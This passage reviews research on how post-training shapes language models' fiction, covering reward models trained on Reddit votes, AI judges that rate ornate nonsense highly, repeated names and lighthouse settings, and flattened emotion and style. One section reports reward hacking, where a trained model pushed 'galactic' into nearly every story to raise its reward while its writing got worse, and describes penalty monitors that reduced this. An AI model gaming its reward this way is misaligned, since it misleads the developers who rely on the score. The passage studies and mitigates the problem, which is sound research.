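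The 78% may still overstate how well these models would guide training, because amateur stories on Reddit probably differ from each other more than stories by the same AI model do. To test this, Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then used their reward model to pick the best and worst. Crowdworkers preferred the story the reward model ranked best 57% of the time and the one it ranked worst 41% of the time. That margin is modest for the top and bottom of 64 stories, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance on the same pairs.

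Fein and colleagues also read 50 of the Reddit pairs to see what made stories popular. Popular stories often had an unexpected twist, a clever punchline or wordplay. Unpopular ones tended to feel dry or confusing, sometimes because a short story had too many characters. A model trained on these votes might add jokes and surprise endings to its stories, unlike the cautious prose people associate with assistants. Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged, so another audience might vote differently.

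In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) used LitBench's reward model to train Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model that had already gone through post-training. The model's reward rose steadily over 200 training steps, but its score on EQ-Bench, a separate creative-writing test that uses an AI judge, peaked at 58.9 and then fell to 54.8. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

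This is an example of reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to raise its score without improving its writing. Stories set in space may well be popular on r/WritingPrompts, and the reward model scored each story separately. Baldo and colleagues reduced the problem with a second language model, which read a sample of the stories every five steps and wrote penalties for habits the reward seemed to encourage. A third model checked each new story for those habits. With the penalties, the EQ-Bench score peaked at 62.1 and was still 60.5 at the end.

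### General readers and trained writers

Contractors and crowdworkers ranked answers for InstructGPT and Anthropic's early assistants. This matters because general readers and trained writers often disagree about AI writing. In a 2024 experiment by Brian Porter and Edouard Machery, non-experts rated AI poems above those of famous poets. *Pron vs Prompt* (2024) had six critics and literary scholars rate writing by GPT-4 and the novelist Patricio Pron. On a scale from 0 to 3, they gave Pron 1.70 for originality of style, and GPT-4 0.36 in Spanish and 0.63 in English.

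Those two experiments used different texts and tasks, so the type of reader may not explain the whole difference. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) makes a cleaner comparison. It showed the same kinds of pairs, each with one excerpt by an expert writer and one by an AI model, to 28 people with training from a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) writing programme and 516 college-educated general readers.

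When the AI models worked from a prompt alone, without further training on an author's books, the trained writers strongly preferred the quality of the human excerpts (odds ratio of 0.13 for the AI writing). General readers leaned toward the AI excerpts, choosing them for quality 50% to 62% of the time, depending on the model. General readers had no significant preference on how well the excerpts matched an author's style.

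General readers also barely agreed with each other. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement about quality was 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the trained writers. So these results show a slight majority for AI prose among people whose tastes otherwise differed, rather than a shared public taste for it.

With β at 0.1, a 62% majority for one of two equally common styles leads the optimal model to use that style about 99% of the time. If the trained writers had supplied the rankings, training could have favored the other style just as strongly.

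One reason for the difference may be that general readers value text they can follow. *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025) asked Czech readers to rate human and AI poems, some in a modern style and some intended as nonsense. For making sense, readers gave the modern AI poems 2.49, the modern human poems 1.61 and the human nonsense poems 1.71, so they found the modern human poems about as hard to make sense of as deliberate nonsense. A rater who has to choose quickly between two poems could easily mistake making sense for being good.

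Most people who ask for a bear story are general readers, and a model that pleases them is doing its job, so it would be too simple to call their preferences wrong and the trained writers' right. But a single reward has to serve both readers who want a clear, cheerful story and readers who want the bear on the ice, and the first group probably supplies more of the rankings.

### Length, layout and disagreement

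Longer stories tend to win. Before Fein and colleagues balanced their data for length, the longer story won in 65% of pairs. Readers may not like length for its own sake, since longer stories may also be better developed, but a reward model can't easily separate the two. When Fein and colleagues trained a reward model without balancing the lengths, it scored the longer story higher in most cases, and its accuracy on the balanced test levelled off at 70%.

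WritingPreferenceBench also matches texts only loosely by length. Its preferred English texts average 1,450 words and its rejected ones 840. A few very long preferred texts account for much of this gap, as the medians are 962 and 792 words. Still, some of the models' success on the benchmark could come from favouring longer texts.

A model trained on a preference for length would add more description of the beach and more conversation with the seal to the bear story. This would most harm very short fiction and endings that depend on stopping early. The scene on the ice ends with "She walked out towards it." Almost anything added after that sentence would weaken the ending, but a reward for length would encourage the model to add more.

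Post-training can make this bias worse in AI judges. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, from the base model through SFT and DPO. At each stage, the model judged pairs of very short stories written by the other family. Training made the judges more sensitive to length and to the order in which the two stories appeared. Developers can cancel out the order effect by showing each pair in both orders, but the length effect needs a separate correction.

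The same experiment is somewhat reassuring about typicality bias, at least in AI judges. Nik Khah and Bahreini expected that training which makes a model's own stories more predictable would also make the model prefer predictable stories when judging. The stories did become more predictable, but when the judges were asked which story was better, no trained judge's preference for the more predictable one grew by as much as one percentage point in the best estimate. With only ten story prompts, they couldn't rule out growth of about five points for the pairs that differed most. OLMo-2's base model slightly preferred predictable stories before any post-training, so a judge can have the bias without learning it from preference data.

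There is less direct evidence about layout in fiction. Fein and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI judges' verdicts on general assistant tasks depended on style more often than on substance. If a reward model learns from such tasks to favor headings and neat sections, a model trained on its scores could give each scene of the bear story a title and end with a summary of the lesson. Annotators for WritingPreferenceBench were instructed to mark down this kind of structure. Their guidelines give a subheading at the start of every paragraph as an example of a rigid, unnatural template.

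Heavy disagreement between raters does a different kind of harm, because a reward model then learns mainly from the few preferences most of them share, such as liking a story that is easy to follow. Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data has a 37% disagreement rate across all kinds of request, and the near-chance agreement among general readers suggests that the problem is worse for fiction. Suppose half of the raters love the thieving bear's account of her own generosity and the other half find it irritating. Against a pleasant, forgettable story, it wins half the time, so the two stories get the same score. If just a few more raters miss the joke, the bear's version scores lower and training starts to remove it.

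### Does training against AI judges produce pseudo-literary prose?

A common complaint about recent models is that their fiction can be so full of striking images that it stops making sense. Some critics blame training with AI judges that reward such images.

The best-known description of the style is "Hydrogen Jukeboxes", an essay by the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist about fiction by R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Alexander (2026), in *Nostalgebraist's Hydrogen Jukeboxes*, discusses the essay's central idea, the "eyeball kick", a flashy phrase that catches the reader's attention at once. The term comes from the poet Allen Ginsberg. An eyeball kick about the bear might be "her hunger was a cathedral of static". One such phrase might work in the right story, but R1 filled its stories with them, partly, in Alexander's view, because it was trying so hard to write well.

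Other models also overuse imagery, at least when the task encourages it. *Dark & Stormy* (2025) had language models imitate entries to the Bulwer-Lytton Fiction Contest, a competition for deliberately terrible opening sentences. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b used more simile, metaphor and onomatopoeia than the human entrants. This is only weak evidence about ordinary fiction, because purple prose is one of the contest's categories.

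The evidence that AI judges reward this style is stronger. The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026) describes an experiment by Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, who asked OpenAI's models to rate short passages out of 10 for literary quality. He began with a man walking down a street in the rain and noticing a surveillance camera, then made the text steadily stranger by adding references to the body, film noir atmosphere and technical jargon. One of the most extreme versions begins "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash". The models consistently rated such nonsense above the plain text, even with reasoning switched on. Heilig found this in every model version he tried, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, the newest at the time.

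Earlier models had the same weakness. In *Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness* (2023), they rated how profound various statements were and gave too much credit to empty ones, such as "The secret of the universe comprehends spiritual creativity".

The wording of the question can make a judge much worse. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested their judges by asking each one to choose between a story and the same words in random order. Every judge passed when asked which text was better, but when asked which was more creative, both base models passed and every trained judge failed. The SFT version of Zephyr chose the scrambled words 87% of the time. These models are small, and Zephyr is old, but a developer who wants more creative stories might well use the word "creative" in the judge's instructions.

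Henry Shevlin, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, told AFP that it wasn't clear to him that people are so different from the models in Heilig's tests. The Czech poetry ratings give his doubt some support, since readers who don't expect serious poetry to make sense may not penalise a text that doesn't. But the annotators for WritingPreferenceBench were told to penalise this kind of writing, including overly ornate sentences and poor word choices such as "quantum" in a non-scientific text.

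Heilig tested how the models rate text, so his results don't show how OpenAI trained them to write it. If developers use these models to score stories during training, the style should spread, according to the theory. Heilig warns that models that judge each other's work could pass these preferences on to later versions. Confirming this for GPT-5 would require knowing which judges scored its fiction during training and what they rewarded.

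Some evidence also suggests that the models rarely write outright nonsense. In *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025), human readers marked expressions that made no sense in context and found only 43 in the passages by GPT-5 and 12 in those by Claude. An image can make sense in context and still be excessive, so this is stronger evidence against nonsense than against overwriting.

One user on OpenAI's developer forum suggests a simpler cause in a thread called *GPT-5 has a temperature issue*. The user thinks GPT-5's temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words, is too high for prose. Setting it to zero in a related model, GPT-5-chat, seemed to fix most of the "light nonsense". A high temperature could explain some odd phrases in GPT-5's stories, but not why the models consistently give high ratings to nonsense written by someone else.

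AI judges can help improve fiction. Fabula, a story-writing app from Google DeepMind, generates several drafts, has a language model list the strengths and weaknesses of each as an expert editor might, and keeps the best one. Mirowski, Wedin and colleagues (2026), in *Fabula*, report that this produces significantly better stories in their own evaluations. Baldo and colleagues also used a language model as a judge, and it helped because it only had to check whether a story showed one of the bad habits on a list, which is a narrower job than rating literary quality.

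## Why do trained models keep telling the same story?

Zhang and colleagues asked a trained model for a story about a bear and printed three of the results. Two open with "The old bear ambled through the morning mist", and in the third the bear ambles through an autumn forest. In all three, the bear has walked the same path for fifteen or twenty years. Another three stories had to begin with "Without a goodbye". In each of them, a woman called Elara has vanished, leaving behind a man called Liam, and her side of the bed is cold.

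The theory predicts some repetition, since preference training can turn a slight preference into a near-certainty. But the theory doesn't explain why the woman is called Elara, and in the models that researchers have followed stage by stage, much of the variety disappears before preference training begins.

### How RLHF got the blame

The term "mode collapse" comes from an older kind of generative network, and a 2022 post on an AI safety forum made it popular for language models. The post described strangely uniform answers from text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model. When asked whether bugs are real, the model often replied in much the same words that there was no one answer. It strongly favoured 97 when asked for a random number up to 100. When it continued a comic story about a lawyer hired by a chatbot, the lawyer kept walking out just as the plot was starting.

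The post attributed the behavior to RLHF, but was later corrected because text-davinci-002 had never been through RLHF. OpenAI had used supervised fine-tuning on answers written by people and on model outputs that raters had scored 7 out of 7. Reinforcement learning therefore wasn't the cause in this model, but the raters' preferences could still have contributed, because their scores determined which outputs the model learned to imitate.

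The post also repeated an anecdote about a model that OpenAI had in fact trained with reinforcement learning, using a reward for positive sentiment. After too much of this training, every story led to a wedding party. In one case, the model stopped partway through a story and began an unrelated one about a wedding.

A reply on the same forum a few months later tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF, and found no fixation on 97. Across several prompts for random numbers, neither the base model nor either of the two trained models was consistently the most varied. The reply concluded that there was no strong reason to expect more collapse from RLHF than from other fine-tuning. That was a fair correction, but variety in a single number is a poor guide to variety in stories, because a model can have plenty of options at each word and still end every story with a wedding.

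In 2024, Hamilton studied 4,374 whole stories from three OpenAI models. The prompts varied the type of story, the audience, and the education, ethnicity, gender and sexual orientation of the author the model had to imitate. The newest model, gpt-3.5-turbo, kept reusing the same material whichever author it was imitating, and it reused the names Amara, Rachel and Mary. The two older models repeated themselves much less.

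Hamilton suspected that OpenAI had overdone the alignment training. The experiment can't confirm this because it had no base model for comparison. One of the two less repetitive models, text-davinci-003, had also been trained with RLHF, so the large increase in repetition came between two RLHF models. The later model had extra fine-tuning for conversation, which may have mattered more.

### Elias and the lighthouse

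Two years later, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) gathered a larger collection of stories in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* by sending five versions of the request "write a story" to Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, 1,000 times each. The prompts gave no subject, length or genre.

Of the resulting 20,000 stories, 88.3% contain at least one of 11 words. Three are names (Elias, Mara and Elara), seven are occupations (keeper, baker, mayor, clockmaker, fisherman, librarian and conductor), and the last is "lighthouse". "Lighthouse" appears in 51.2% of the stories, "keeper" in 48.1% and "Elias" in 26.5%. Claude gave 56% of its stories the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". With another 50 common words added to the list, 98% of the stories contain at least one.

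The 88.3% figure slightly overstates the repetition, because a baker or a mayor could appear in any story about a village. The lighthouses are harder to explain, because they are rare in human stories. Of 272,600 human stories collected from r/WritingPrompts, 235 mention a lighthouse and 50 have a character called Elias.

Reddit's writers were responding to many different prompts, though, while the models were given no ideas to start from. People who have to invent a story from nothing might also fall back on a few stock ideas, and Hamilton and Mimno didn't ask any people to try. Still, it is hard to believe that half of them would think of a lighthouse.

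Models reuse the same character names even when they are given a subject. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) had 20 models write stories in English, Spanish, French and German, each built around five given pictograms. Without countermeasures, a model gave its most common name to more than a fifth of its named characters on average. Elara, Elias and Leo were among the five most common names in all four languages. Leo accounted for 16.6% of the characters in the French stories but only 0.7% of births in France, where it is a popular name.

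The subject did help vary the rest of the story. The average similarity between two stories was 0.27 with the pictograms and 0.31 without them, on a scale where 1 means the same meaning.

When Mozo Quesada and colleagues banned each model's 20 most common names, the models began to repeat other names instead. Google's Gemma 3 switched to Hemlock, and Ministral 3 replaced Elias with Veyra. So a developer couldn't end the habit by deleting a few particular names from the training data. A model seems to use whichever allowed name is most probable most often, as expected from the sharpening described earlier.

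Reasoning before answering didn't reduce the repetition either. Four families of models in the experiment had a version that reasons first, and those versions repeated names at least as much as the others.

### Tracing the lighthouse through the training data

Unlike the developers of Claude, Gemini and GPT, the Allen Institute publishes its models' training data, so Hamilton and Mimno could search OLMo 3's training data for the 11 words. The table shows how often four of the words occur per million words in 2,700 contemporary novels, in OLMo 3's training data, and in the stories the model wrote.

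| Word | Published novels | Fiction in OLMo 3's web data | Stories in its post-training data | Stories OLMo 3 wrote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elias | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 | 893 |
| Mara | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 | 85 |
| Elara | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 | 6,626 |
| lighthouse | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 1,959 |

The post-training data explain some of the habit, at least for the names, but novels and web fiction clearly don't. The name Elara is 90 times as common in the post-training data as in web fiction, and about 60 times as common in the model's own stories as in the post-training data. The lighthouse is harder to explain, because it is only about twice as common in the post-training stories as in web fiction, but nearly 200 times as common in what the model writes.

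Hamilton and Mimno found 78,958 stories in the post-training data, of which 3,053 contain at least one of the 11 words. The share rises with each stage, from 3.0% of the stories in the SFT data to 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the data for reinforcement learning. (The counts by stage add up to 3,010, a small discrepancy that doesn't affect the pattern.)

The rising share doesn't necessarily mean that preference training teaches the model to write about lighthouses. About 70% of the stories with these words are in the SFT data, which contain far more stories overall. For the DPO pairs, Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred answers. If 8% of the rejected stories also mention Elias or a lighthouse, the pairs give the model no obvious reason to favour either. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from answers it writes itself, so a story stored in the dataset may not teach it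 anything.

They also collected stories only from the finished OLMo 3 model, although the institute has also released the SFT and DPO versions. If the SFT version already writes about Elias half the time, DPO can't have started the pattern.

Hamilton and Mimno found documents that contain the words, but didn't show that a model trained without those documents would write about something else. So Mozo Quesada and colleagues go too far in describing this research as tracing the pattern all the way to its source documents.

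Hamilton and Mimno speculate that 3.8% of the stories have so much influence because alignment training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content. Both are common in OLMo 3's post-training stories, many of which are fan fiction about Japanese media, video games and American cartoons. A story about a lighthouse keeper called Elias involves neither. If they are right, harmlessness training narrows even stories that have nothing to do with harm.

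Hamilton and Mimno leave this idea for future work, and it is still untested. It would also explain only part of the problem. A model that avoids cartoon characters and sex can still write an enormous number of stories, and avoidance doesn't explain why it writes about a lighthouse rather than a railway station.

A simpler explanation is that the words are much more common in stories that answer open requests than the overall figure of 3.8%. Someone who asks for fan fiction about a particular cartoon gets that cartoon's characters, so most of the 78,958 stories teach the model little about what to write when it has a free choice. Suppose 1,000 of them answer a request as open as "write a story", and 600 of those contain one of the words. A model that imitated its data perfectly would then use one of the words in 60% of its answers to such a request, and preference training would only need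 to increase that majority.

The sources of the stories give this explanation some support. Only 2.6% of the stories derived from WildChat, a collection of real people's conversations with ChatGPT, contain any of the words, compared with 20.4% of those from a dataset of requests with several formal constraints. The lighthouse stories also cluster with generic fiction rather than fan fiction. But nobody has counted how many of the 78,958 stories answer an open request, so the figure of 600 in 1,000 is only an illustration.

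The names could easily have come from other AI models. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) report in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* that the SFT examples for the reasoning version of OLMo 3 came from just two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. If those two already tended to use the name Elara, OLMo 3 could have learned it by imitating them.

### Do different companies' models write the same story?

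Trained models share a setting more than they share character names. All four models in Hamilton and Mimno's study write about lighthouses, from about 1,300 mentions per million words for GPT to about 9,000 for Claude. But Elias appears mainly in Gemini's stories, with about 10,750 mentions per million words against 9 for Claude. Mara appears mainly in GPT's stories and almost never in Gemini's, while Elara appears mainly in OLMo's. Hamilton and Mimno write that there is little difference between the models, which is true of the lighthouse and of how much each model repeats itself, but not of the names.

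Mozo Quesada and colleagues found similar differences in a larger group of models. In English, Gemma 3 favours a different name, Tiber. The chance that two characters in a model's stories share a name is about 4% for GPT-5.4 Nano and 19% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Only 12% of Llama 3.3's stories contain a proper name.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Jiang and colleagues, is the best-known work on similarity between different companies' models. According to Karouzos and colleagues, it shows that aligned models from many families and of many sizes give very similar answers to open-ended requests. A user who switches to another company's model may therefore get much the same story, with only small changes such as a new name for the lighthouse keeper.

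It is less clear why models from separate companies should converge. Hamilton and Mimno think all current models were probably trained on the same kind of preference data, but nobody outside the companies can check this. Another likely cause is training on other models' outputs. OLMo 3 was trained on outputs from models made by OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba, and other developers may do something similar. Developers could also get similar stories independently if their raters and AI judges favor the same kind of writing. More than one of these explanations could be true, and the published stories are compatible with all of them.

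### Which training step removes the variety?

Karouzos and colleagues measured variety after each training stage for two versions of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3: Instruct, which answers directly, and Think, which reasons before answering. Each model wrote 16 stories per prompt, and the score is roughly how many of the 16 were really different from one another. Zhang and colleagues did the same for poems with Tülu 3 70B, an earlier model from the same institute. Their score is a percentage that rises as the poems differ more in meaning.

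| Stage | OLMo 3 Instruct, stories | OLMo 3 Think, stories | Tülu 3 70B, poems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 6.9 | 6.9 | 45.4% |
| After SFT | 3.2 | 2.9 | 20.8% |
| After DPO | 2.8 | 2.6 | 10.8% |

In all three cases, SFT removes more than half of the variety before the model is trained on any ranked pairs. Tülu 3 loses 24.6 points during SFT and another 10.0 during DPO. The DPO loss is proportionally almost as large, because it is nearly half of the variety left in Tülu 3's poems after SFT. In OLMo 3, DPO removes only 10% to 13% of what is left. The last step, RLVR, lowers Instruct from 2.8 to 2.6 and leaves Think unchanged.

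Part of the drop in variety during SFT is harmless. A base model often fails to write a story at all, and a failed attempt counts as variety if it differs from the others. When Karouzos and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini compare the stories, it chose the SFT models' over the base model's more than 90% of the time. On tasks with checkable answers, they could calculate how much of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. It was more than 90% for one set of programming problems, but only about 17% for a test of following instructions. Nobody can do the same calculation for stories, because they have no correct answers to check against.

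The fall during DPO is smaller but harder to excuse this way. The model already writes proper stories and poems by then, so most of what disappears should be acceptable writing.

DPO affected Tülu 3's poems much more than OLMo 3's stories, but the models, tasks and scores all differ, so the gap may not have a single cause. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO has little left to remove when SFT has already narrowed a model's output. If the preferred and rejected answers are both close to what the model usually writes, training on them barely changes the model. This fits their average over 15 tasks, most of which aren't creative. The Think version lost 62% of the base model's variety at SFT and only 4% at DPO, while the Instruct version, whose SFT data came from more sources, lost 38% and then 23%. For stories, both versions lost most of their variety at SFT, so the broader data made less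 difference.

Other experiments suggest that preference training causes more of the narrowing. Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025), cited by Karouzos and colleagues, found the steepest drop in variety at DPO when models wrote narratives. Kirk and colleagues (2024), cited by Skobelev and colleagues, found that RLHF reduced variety in summaries but made no meaningful difference to general instruction following. Which stage causes the most narrowing therefore seems to depend on the data and the task, so results from one model shouldn't be treated as a general rule about SFT or DPO.

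Reinforcement learning alone seems to do little harm to stories. Karouzos and colleagues also tested OLMo 3 base models trained only with reinforcement learning on mathematics, code or instructions, without SFT or DPO. Their stories scored between 6.7 and 7.0, about the same as the base model's. But they were no better than the base model's, winning about half of the comparisons.

The same experiment helps explain why the early argument about random numbers was hard to settle. From the base model to the Think version, the variety of words in the stories rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The trained model's wording varies widely, but its stories are much the same. Anyone who measured only word choice would conclude that post-training had made the stories more varied.

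### Original poems and pleasant ones

Readers may not mind the sameness. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared four-line poems by the base version of Llama 3.1 70B with poems by two assistants built from it, Meta's own and Tülu 3. They held contests on four subjects (coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones), with five poems from each model. Crowdworkers saw two poems at a time and, in separate sets of comparisons, chose the more original one, the more pleasant one or the one they preferred.

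The base model's poem won for originality on all four subjects. For pleasantness, the two assistants won two contests each and the base model won none. For overall preference, Tülu 3 won two contests, and Meta's assistant and the base model won one each.

The coffee poems illustrate the difference. The base model's poem, which is odd and rather clumsy, begins "Adenosine wrapped in caffeine" and then describes what happens in the drinker's synapses. Tülu 3's poem is generic, with a rich aroma and a description of coffee as "a soothing friend".

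Across the poems, raters' preferences correlated with pleasantness (0.34) but hardly at all with originality (−0.08). If raters like these supplied the rankings, preference training would reward pleasantness but not originality.

The experiment was small, with 60 comparisons to rank 15 poems in each contest. Counting only the winning poem also favours a model with uneven output, which is more likely to produce something exceptional. The base model's median rank for preference was 10.5 out of 15, the worst of the three models, so the result doesn't mean that base models are better poets. It does suggest that a base model can write a few poems that readers find more original than anything its assistants wrote, along with many that they don't enjoy.

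West and Potts also asked for random whole numbers from 0 to 10. The trained models chose 7 far too often, and Meta's assistant chose it most of the time. The base model also chose 7 most often, but only by a small margin, so training seems to have exaggerated an existing bias here. In the 2022 forum post, however, text-davinci-002's ranking of the numbers had no visible relation to a base model's. Both effects may explain the lighthouse, with SFT introducing it as a new default and preference training making it more dominant. Testing this would require asking the base, SFT and DPO versions of the same model for stories with no set subject, and counting how many include a lighthouse.

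### Models that vary more than people do

The findings of Skobelev and colleagues are the main reason not to treat collapse as inevitable. The two models that varied more than human programmers were both versions of Qwen 3.5 that Alibaba had already trained as assistants, so post-training doesn't always leave a model less varied than people.

However, this finding is weaker than it sounds, because Skobelev and colleagues compared human solutions that had passed the tests with model programs that only had to be readable as code. Some of the extra variety may therefore come from wrong answers, just as some of a base model's variety comes from failed stories. They also tested surveys and programs rather than fiction.

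Their SFT results are more useful for explaining the lighthouses. They trained their four models further on answers written by people. With more than about 3,000 examples from a survey, every model's typical variety came within 10% of the human level. On the programming tasks, all four models also moved towards the human level, whether they had started above or below it. Training on too few examples could move a model away from the human level. One Qwen model that started close to it on an American survey became more than twice as repetitive as the respondents before it recovered.

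They also proved that the gap between the model's repetitiveness and that of the people it imitates can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence between their distributions. As the model learns the human distribution and this divergence approaches zero, its variety must therefore approach theirs.

SFT therefore moves a model towards the variety of the answers it learns from, whether that variety is narrow or wide. For OLMo 3 Think, those answers came from two AI models. If thousands of people had written the stories instead, the model might have learned thousands of ways to respond to "write a story". Skobelev and colleagues didn't apply preference training after SFT, so their results can't show how much of that variety would remain after it.

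## What happens to conflict, surprise and style within a story or poem?

Two stories with different characters and settings can still feel alike because they move at the same pace and keep to the same mood. Counting repeated names or settings, such as lighthouses, would miss this similarity, which only shows up when someone follows a story from one sentence to the next.

Li and colleagues studied stories from the base, SFT, DPO and RLVR versions of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. They measured a loss of variation in theme, emotion and style compared with human stories, which they call narrative flattening.

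### Four versions of a model continue the same stories

The human stories came from three collections. The largest has 3,023 short stories that *The New Yorker* published between 1945 and 2019. The second, Tell Me a Story, has 230 stories by 28 recruited writers who worked from prompts and revised their drafts in workshops. The third has 100 stories from StoryStar, a free website that publishes stories without reviewing them first.

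Li and colleagues cut each story after 40%, 60%, 80% and 90% of its sentences. They had every version of the model write five continuations from each cut, and compared these with the author's own text. They also instructed the trained versions to keep the original tone, style and voice, but gave the base model only the story so far.

The first measure is how unevenly a story moves between topics. A separate model turns each sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the distance between the lists for neighbouring sentences measures how far the topic jumps. Unevenness is the standard deviation of these jumps divided by their average. Suppose the bear sniffs the ice, listens, takes a step and stops, each in its own sentence, and a fifth sentence is about a village in April. If the four jumps are 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.4, their average is 1.1 and their standard deviation is 0.17,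 so the unevenness is 0.16. Four jumps of 1.1 would have the same average but an unevenness of zero.

To measure emotion, a classifier gives each sentence one of 28 labels, which Li and colleagues then group. "Conflict" covers anger, annoyance, disapproval and disgust. "Surprise" here also covers curiosity, confusion and realisation. If two of ten sentences about the bear and the seal are labelled as anger, conflict is 20%. The score measures conflict in the wording rather than the plot, so a sentence in which the bear calmly decides to eat her friend could be labelled neutral.

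The two measures of style use a model that represents how a sentence is written, as independently of its subject as possible. Distance is how far the language model's sentences, as a group, are from the human ones. Spread is how much the style varies between continuations, relative to human text. If ten writers told the bear's story, one might write a letter, another a fable and another a police report. A language model that wrote ten fables would have very little spread, even if each fable was good.

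### What changes at each stage

The table gives the results for the *New Yorker* stories.

| Version | Unevenness of topic jumps | Conflict | Surprise | Neutral | Style distance from human text | Style spread (human = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human text | 0.104 | 20.0% | 21.0% | 28.7% | – | 1.00 |
| Base model | 0.096 | 46.7% | 32.5% | 13.2% | 0.25 | 6.03 |
| After SFT | 0.089 | 10.6% | 26.0% | 35.0% | 0.41 | 0.84 |
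| After DPO | 0.081 | 8.4% | 13.6% | 43.1% | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| After RLVR | 0.081 | 7.7% | 13.0% | 45.1% | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Conflict drops 39 points between the base model and RLVR, and 36 of those points are lost at SFT. Surprise falls mostly at DPO, from above the human level to well below it. DPO also accounts for about half of the drop in unevenness and reduces the spread in style from 0.84 to 0.49. RLVR adds very little to any of these changes.

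The step from SFT to DPO gives clearer evidence about training, because the prompt format also changes between the base model and SFT. Li and colleagues also compared the five continuations that each version wrote from the same cutoff point. Relative to the base model's, their variation in style was 0.83 after SFT, 0.37 after DPO and 0.43 after RLVR, so preference training reduced variation in style more than SFT did. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 models, however, SFT caused most of the loss in variety of meaning.

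The split between stages is less clear in the other two collections. In Tell Me a Story, surprise drops from 33% to 16% at SFT and then only to 14% at DPO, and all of the loss in unevenness happens at SFT. StoryStar falls in between, with sizeable drops at both stages. So DPO can flatten a story further, but how much depends on the kind of story the model is continuing.

The base model's results for *The New Yorker* are odd and need some caution. Its continuations average about 500 words but only 12 sentences, or roughly 41 words per sentence, compared with about 16 in the human text. Li and colleagues used a fairly high temperature of 1.2, which can easily make a base model ramble. They suggest that the extra conflict comes from emotionally charged genres on the web, but that doesn't explain why it appears only with *The New Yorker*. In the other two collections, the base model's share of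 conflict is within about a percentage point of the human share.

Some of the drop in conflict from 47% to 11% may therefore only reflect SFT teaching the model to write normal sentences. The spread of 6.03 is inflated too, because a style average based on a few sentences is noisy. When Li and colleagues based every average on eight sentences, the base model's spread was 2.5 times the human level. The trained versions were still far below the human level, at 0.44 times after SFT and 0.27 times after DPO.

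### Cuts and bridges

Li and colleagues read pairs of continuations in which the human and RLVR versions had very different unevenness scores. The human writers often cut from one thing to another without warning, while the trained model tended to write the connecting material. In one story, friends are drinking in a pub. The human author jumps from that night to election day, but the model's version stays in the pub, where the narrator has one idea after another for a street dance.

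In another example, a snorkeller is floating peacefully. The human author interrupts with a clanging bell that calls everyone back to the boat for lunch. In the model's version, a shadow crosses the sand, and the swimmer freezes and hovers until it dissolves. The model's version is arguably more exciting, yet its unevenness is 0.11, compared with 0.42 for the human version. A text can therefore score low even when something happens in it, as long as it keeps moving in steps of about the same size.

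The trained model's average jump is slightly larger than the human one (1.167 compared with 1.133), but its jumps vary less in size. Li and colleagues also shuffled the sentences within each continuation and measured the variation again. Shuffling reduced it by 0.023 in human text and by only 0.005 in the RLVR text. The trained model's jumps are therefore almost as even in their intended order as in a random one, whereas human writers stay on one subject and then leave it abruptly.

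### Is this just good editing?

Li and colleagues consider the objection that post-training may simply make the base model's writing more disciplined, since a good editor also removes excess emotion, smooths out erratic passages and makes the style consistent. They give two replies.

One claim is that the trained model overshoots, so that its writing is more emotionally muted than human writing and further from it than the base model's was. The paper's own figures only partly support this. In the *New Yorker* continuations, conflict falls from 27 points above the human level in the base model to 12 below it in the trained model, and surprise falls from 11.5 above to 8 below, so both end closer to human text. Only neutral narration ends further away, and only slightly, rising from 15.5 points below the human level to 16.4 above.

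The overshoot may also be specific to OLMo. Li and colleagues ran the same test on the base and final versions of Qwen2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B. On *New Yorker* stories, the combined share of conflict and surprise fell steeply in all three but ended within about two points of the human level. Qwen's fell from 67.6% to 38.9%, compared with 41.0% for humans. OLMo's ended at 20.7%, about half the human level. Taken alone, the other three models' results on emotion would support the editing explanation fairly well. Topic jumps also became more even in all three, while the results for style were mixed.

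The other reply is that stories in *The New Yorker* are professionally edited, and the trained OLMo model differs more from them than from the amateur collections. The model's combined share of conflict and surprise is 20 points below the human level for *The New Yorker*, but only 7 below for Tell Me a Story and 6 below for StoryStar. This is a better argument, although one magazine's taste isn't the only standard of good editing.

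The best argument against the editing explanation is that the three sets of continuations become so similar in style, since a good editor wouldn't give every author the same voice. The human texts differ sharply between collections, with a stylistic distance of up to 0.61. After RLVR, the largest distance between the model's continuations of those collections is 0.01, even though it had instructions to keep each story's style.

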